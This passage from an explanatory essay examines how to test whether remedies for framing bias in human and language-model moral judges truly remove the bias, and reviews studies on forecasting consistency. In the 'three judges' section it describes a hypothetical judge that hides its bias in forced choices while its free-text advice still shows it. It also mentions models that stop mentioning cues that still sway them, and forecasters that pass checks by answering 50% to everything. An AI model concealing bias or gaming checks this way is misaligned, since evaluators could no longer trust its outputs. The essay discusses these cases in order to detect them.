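Suppose there are 200 raters in each half, and every one of them ends up giving the same answer to both texts. Their first answers were 70% approval for dry homes and 30% for flooded homes. The final answers could still come out in several ways:

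| Final approval, dry homes first | Final approval, flooded homes first | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | Raters kept their first answers |
| 65% | 40% | Many raters kept their first answers, and some reconsidered |
| 55% | 55% | The order no longer matters |
| 70% | 70% | The order no longer matters, but the dry-homes text may have won |
| 30% | 70% | Raters adopted whatever the second text suggested |

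In the second row, no rater's verdict flips between the two texts, yet final approval differs by 25 points depending on which text came first. With 200 raters in each half, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 35 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At least 25% of the raters would have reached the opposite final verdict if they had read the texts in the other order. Reconciling the versions removed all of the visible inconsistency but reduced the framing effect only from 40 points to 25.

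A simple model gives an idea of how many raters anchored on their first answer. Let a be the share who kept that answer whatever they read next, and let m be the final approval rate among the rest, who settle on a view that doesn't depend on order. If the raters who anchor are otherwise like everyone else, then:

- 0.70a + (1 − a)m = 0.65
- 0.30a + (1 − a)m = 0.40

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.40a = 0.25, so a is 62.5%. Putting this back into either equation gives an m of about 57%. The plain average of the two orders, 65% and 40%, is 52.5%, which would understate approval among the raters who really reconsidered. The model is crude, because people with firm views are probably more likely to keep their first answer, but it shows that anchoring alone can shift the average by a few points.

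The researcher can also test whether giving an early answer causes the difference between orders by having half the raters in each order read both texts before they answer anything. If the difference is 25 points among those who answered after the first text and 8 points among those who didn't, then committing to an answer accounts for 17 of the 25 points. The simplest improvement would then be to stop asking for the first answer. If the difference stays near 25 points, reading one text first is enough to shape the verdict.

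Showing that an order effect has gone takes more raters than detecting a large one. By the formula used for testing reflection, about 59 raters in each order give an 80% chance of a significant result if the real difference is between 65% and 40%. Estimating a difference to within 5 points either way takes about 770 raters in each order when approval is near 50%. A small study that finds no significant order effect could easily have missed one of 10 points.

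## Testing whether the bias was removed, hidden or replaced

Randomising which text raters read first shows whether they anchored on their first answer, but a remedy can pass that test and still fail in other ways. The wording may still influence a judge's free-form advice, or an untested kind of framing may still sway its verdicts. A fuller check uses seven comparisons, which work for any of the remedies and for both people and models.

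### The procedure

Some of the work comes before the remedy. The researcher sets aside a held-out framing, meaning a kind of framing that the remedy never uses, records the judge's answers to every version, and repeats some questions to measure retest noise. After the remedy, the researcher should:

1. Test the held-out framing. If its gap is as large as before, the remedy has at best dealt with the particular wordings it used.
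2. Change a morally relevant fact. If the judgment used to respond to that fact and no longer does, the remedy has dulled the judge.
3. Repeat the remedy with another reference framing, or with another text for raters to read first. If the final answer follows the starting text, the remedy imposed it.
4. Compare each framing's answer before and after. If only one answer moved, the remedy may have copied the other.
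5. Look at individual cases. If they flip between framings more often than retest noise predicts, opposite effects are cancelling in the average.
6. Ask for advice in free text. If the advice still differs between framings although the forced choices match, the remedy has hidden the bias.
7. Test again later. If the gap has come back, the remedy wore off.

A comparison group should go through every step except the remedy, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that some judgments change within a week even without a remedy.

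### Choosing what to hold out

A new paraphrase is too easy a test of whether a remedy removed the bias. In the Reddit study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the verdicts on 37.9% of the dilemmas held under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. A researcher who had tested only surface edits would have called those verdicts robust. The held-out framing should therefore vary a different feature from the one used in training. If a remedy trained a judge on texts that count either the homes that stayed dry or the homes that flooded, the test could vary where a reporter is standing, once the researcher has checked that this is a nuisance feature.

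*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) uses a design that could expose a bias a model has learned to hide. It presents each dilemma without the person's demographic group, with the group stated as a label, and with a logic puzzle from which the model must infer the group. A model that has learned to be careful around labels may be less careful when it has to infer the group. The puzzle also makes the task harder, so the cleanest comparison is between two equally difficult puzzles that identify different groups.

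With human raters, the held-out framing should appear on cases they haven't seen, so that they can't just repeat an earlier answer.

If the judge fails on a held-out framing and the researcher adjusts the remedy until the judge passes, the remedy has been fitted to that framing, so the next test needs a new one.

### A relevance control from medicine

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) ran both halves of the test. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and changed the wording in some versions and the moral content in others. In one dilemma, doctors must either keep a very premature baby with severe brain bleeds on a ventilator, as the parents ask, or remove the breathing tube and provide comfort care.

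They picked out the phrases in each case that carried the values at stake, such as a patient's wishes, and had a model paraphrase them at five intensities, from 20% to 100% of the words changed. In a separate condition they reversed the values, so that a patient who had wanted treatment A now wanted treatment B. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each version ten times:

| What changed | Decisions that departed from the model's usual one |
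|---|---|
| Nothing (retest) | 3% |
| The wording, at any of the five intensities | Under 9% |
| The values at stake | 23% |

A model whose answers no longer depended on the values would have scored about 3% in the last row, so insensitivity alone doesn't explain these models' stability under paraphrase.

The models may have been right not to change their answers in some of the other 77% of cases. Suppose a model recommends treatment B although the patient wants A. If the patient now wants B, the model has one more reason to recommend B and shouldn't change its answer. If half the reversals were of this kind and none of those decisions flipped, about 46% of the rest would have flipped. Each case also involves at least two values, so a value that the rewrite didn't change could still decide the verdict. A relevance control is more informative when the researcher predicts, for each case, which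 way the judgment should move.

Chandak and colleagues say the paraphrase rates are statistically indistinguishable from the retest rate, but their main test compares ranks, so it can miss a few cases that flip constantly if most cases never flip in either condition. A six-point increase in the flip rate could come from all cases flipping slightly more often or from three of the 50 cases flipping every time.

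Agreement with people on the original cases doesn't replace a relevance control. GPT-4o-mini matched the human answer on 65% of the dilemmas that Sauter and Schirmer put to people, but when they added context, the correlation between its shifts and people's was only 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the kind of context. Sauter and Schirmer could also strengthen or weaken a model's response to context by steering its internal activations. A remedy could plausibly weaken that response by accident, so the researcher should measure its size before and after applying the remedy.

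### Individual cases, free text and later versions

*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) illustrates how much variation between cases an average can hide. Nine models labelled sentences as fair or unfair, and each sentence came in 27 linguistic variants. For fair sentences, GPT-4o and two other models had a median flip rate near zero. Their medians for unfair sentences were much higher, and some sentences flipped in almost every variant. Publishing the flip rate for every case, or at least for the worst ten, would let readers see such cases.

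Free text matters because a forced choice can create or conceal a result. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares models' one-line choices between two actions with their arguments in long answers to the same dilemmas. Huang went further by using forced choices, 48 rating formats and 12 free-text framings.

When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose from their clinical study, about 99% of replies still recommended one of the two options. They also counted how many sentences of each reply discussed each value. This count is useful for the floodgate case, where two replies may both recommend opening the gate while one mostly discusses the homes that stay dry and the other the homes that flood. Searching the replies for remarks about the wording isn't enough, because fine-tuning can stop a model from mentioning a cue that still affects its answer.

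Retesting a model later mostly means testing its next version. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their survey with GPT-5.6 Sol, its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. A developer who relies on an instruction or a steering vector should rerun all the checks after each update, because the remedy was fitted to the previous version.

### Three judges with no gap

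Suppose a developer tries three remedies on copies of one model, producing judges A, B and C. Each judge considers 100 versions of the floodgate decision and answers 20 times per text. Every remedy uses a starting text, and the judge either has to match the answer to that text or reads it first. In the original run, the starting text was the one about dry homes. The held-out framing is a news report with the same facts, filed from either the larger district or the smaller one.

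| Check | Before any remedy | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, dry-homes text / flooded-homes text | 70% / 30% | 52% / 52% | 50% / 50% | 70% / 70% |
| Approval, report from larger / smaller district | 65% / 35% | 53% / 51% | 66% / 34% | 71% / 69% |
| Fall in approval if the smaller district has a hospital | 30 points | 29 points | 31 points | 28 points |
| Approval after repeating the remedy from the flooded-homes text | – | 51% / 51% | 49% / 49% | 30% / 30% |
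| Versions whose usual verdict differs between the two texts | 42 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Versions whose usual verdict differs when the same text comes twice | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Free-text advice in favour, dry / flooded | 68% / 33% | 52% / 50% | 64% / 37% | 70% / 69% |
| Approval three months later, dry / flooded | 70% / 31% | 53% / 51% | 51% / 50% | 70% / 70% |

With 2,000 answers per text, two approval rates can differ by about 3 points by chance, so the one- and two-point gaps are not evidence of a real difference.

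The bias appears to have been removed from Judge A. The text no longer changes its verdicts or advice, a new kind of framing doesn't change them either, and the starting text made no difference. The hospital still affects its judgments. These results don't rule out a bias that every version shares, such as a reluctance to act, or sensitivity to a framing that the developer didn't think to try.

Judge B's bias is hidden. Its yes-or-no verdicts match on the original pair, but its free-text advice differs by 27 points between the same two texts, so the number of homes still influences the judge. If the advice had matched too, the failure on the news reports could have had a milder explanation, that the remedy had removed one framing effect and left a separate one in place.

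Judge C shows imposition, but it passes most of the checks. Its answers are stable across news reports, formats and months, and it responds properly to the hospital. The first warning is that approval rose by 40 points for the flooded-homes text and didn't move for the dry-homes text. This is weak evidence on its own, because a good remedy would also leave the dry-homes answer alone if it had been right from the start. But when the remedy was repeated starting from the flooded-homes text, approval was 30% instead of 70%, which shows that the developer's choice of starting text had decided the answer.

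A judge that approved of every version would have no gap anywhere in the table. We could still detect it from the hospital case, where its approval would not fall at all.

With only 200 human raters per text, chance alone could produce a gap of about 10 points, so judge A's two-point gap on the held-out framing would be weak evidence for any conclusion.

### What can serve as an outside standard

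None of the seven checks measures whether 52% is a good answer. The developer could look up the answer to a factual question, but must rely on three partial substitutes when the question is moral.

The easiest test cases to collect are those on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian. If the judge gets these wrong after the remedy is applied, the remedy has damaged it. But getting them right is weak evidence about the hard cases, because a judge that finds a case clear will usually answer correctly whatever its biases. The researcher should also gather the consensus under several framings, because a consensus gathered under only one may have the same bias as the judge.

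Consensus is often lacking where it would be most useful. In 24 of the 50 clinical dilemmas, neither option won support from more than 70% of the 25 doctors who answered. The models still gave nearly the same answer each time. Their consistency on a case had almost no relation to how much the doctors agreed, so a stable answer is not evidence of consensus.

Logical constraints apply even when people disagree about the case. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) explains that a particular relation between questions requires a particular relation between their correct answers, whatever those answers are. The framework assumes that a correct answer exists, which some philosophers deny for ethics. But it is contradictory on any view to say that a donation is required and that it is permissible not to make it. These constraints rule out some combinations of answers but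 don't choose between the rest. Judge C, for example, satisfies them at 70% and would satisfy them equally well at 30%.

The third substitute is what people still endorse once they know about the effect. Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, pointed out that calling something a framing effect assumes people would agree the two situations are equivalent, and that nobody had tested this. She reserved the term "true framing effect" for cases in which a person answers two versions differently but agrees that both should be treated alike. In the floodgate case, a researcher could show raters both texts, tell them that approval differs by 40 points between the two, and ask which answer they stand by and whether the wording should matter.

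This comes closest to giving an answer for hard cases, but the original framing can also affect what people endorse, so the researcher should again compare raters who started from different texts. If both groups endorse approval at about the same rate, there is a reasonable case for using that rate as a target. Asking a model what it endorses requires another prompt, whose wording can also affect the answer, so people's endorsements are a better standard than the model's.

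### Whether consistency brings accuracy

Whether a more consistent judge is also a better one has to be tested against an outside standard. Forecasting allows such a test because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) gave language models sets of related questions about the future and checked the answers against ten consistency rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and a paraphrase should get the same probability as the original. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

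More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, though the strength of the link varied greatly between rules. Violations of the conditional rule, which says that the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both, correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The correlations were 0.57 and 0.13 for paraphrases, and 0.60 and −0.36 for opposites. These two rules are the most like tests of moral framing, and greater consistency on them clearly went with greater accuracy on the website questions but not on the news questions. Some of the link arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

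Paleka and colleagues then made one forecaster, GPT-4o-mini, more consistent. Their program asked it a question together with the question's opposite or a paraphrase, replaced the answers with the nearest consistent ones, and repeated the process up to four times. For a paraphrase, this amounts to averaging the log-odds. A forecast failed a check if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. These are the results on news questions after four rounds:

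| | Original forecaster | Opposites made consistent | Paraphrases made consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed checks on opposites | 43% | 9% | 44% |
| Failed checks on paraphrases | 27% | 17% | 3% |
| Failed checks on "A and B" | 20% | 65% | 12% |
| Failed conditional checks | 88% | 96% | 95% |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 |

Enforcing consistency between opposites and enforcing it between paraphrases each made the model more consistent on the targeted rule. The treatment for opposites also made the forecasts less accurate and more than tripled the failures on "A and B", a rule it did not enforce. The treatment for paraphrases improved accuracy slightly. This difference may be because the model handles negated questions badly, so mixing in those answers made better ones worse. The same could happen with "should" and "should not" if a model misreads the negative version.

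Paleka and colleagues also point out that a forecaster can pass several checks, including those on opposites and paraphrases, by saying 50% to everything.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains why forcing forecasts to be consistent can make them more or less accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest repair is to set both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was correct and the repair makes it wrong. Raising the first figure to 50% or lowering the second to 40% would also make them consistent, and the forecaster can't tell from the two numbers alone which to trust. A developer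 who has only the 70% and the 30% for the floodgate has the same problem.

They compared several repairs on forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search:

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Impossible orderings, as in the election example |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the numbers consistent | 2.8% better | All removed |
| Untrained language model | 4.0% worse | All removed |
| Average of ten runs | 6.6% better | Reduced by 53% |
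| Model trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast | 9.3% better | Reduced by 83% |

Of the two repairs among these four that achieved perfect consistency, one produced the smallest gain and the other the only loss. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so much of the benefit came from comparing the evidence behind conflicting answers.

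Training a model to forecast seems to improve its consistency somewhat more dependably than training it for consistency improves its forecasts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to forecast, then tested it with the checks from Paleka and colleagues. The model's violations fell by 15% on the measure used in the table of failed checks and by 4% on another, though it became less consistent on opposites.

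For moral judgments, the forecasting results favour remedies that compare the reasons given under each framing over remedies that only adjust the verdicts. But Yuan and colleagues trained their model partly on how events had turned out, and no later event reveals the right verdict in a floodgate dilemma. A developer could train on consensus cases instead, but couldn't use them to test whether the skill would carry over to cases on which people disagree.
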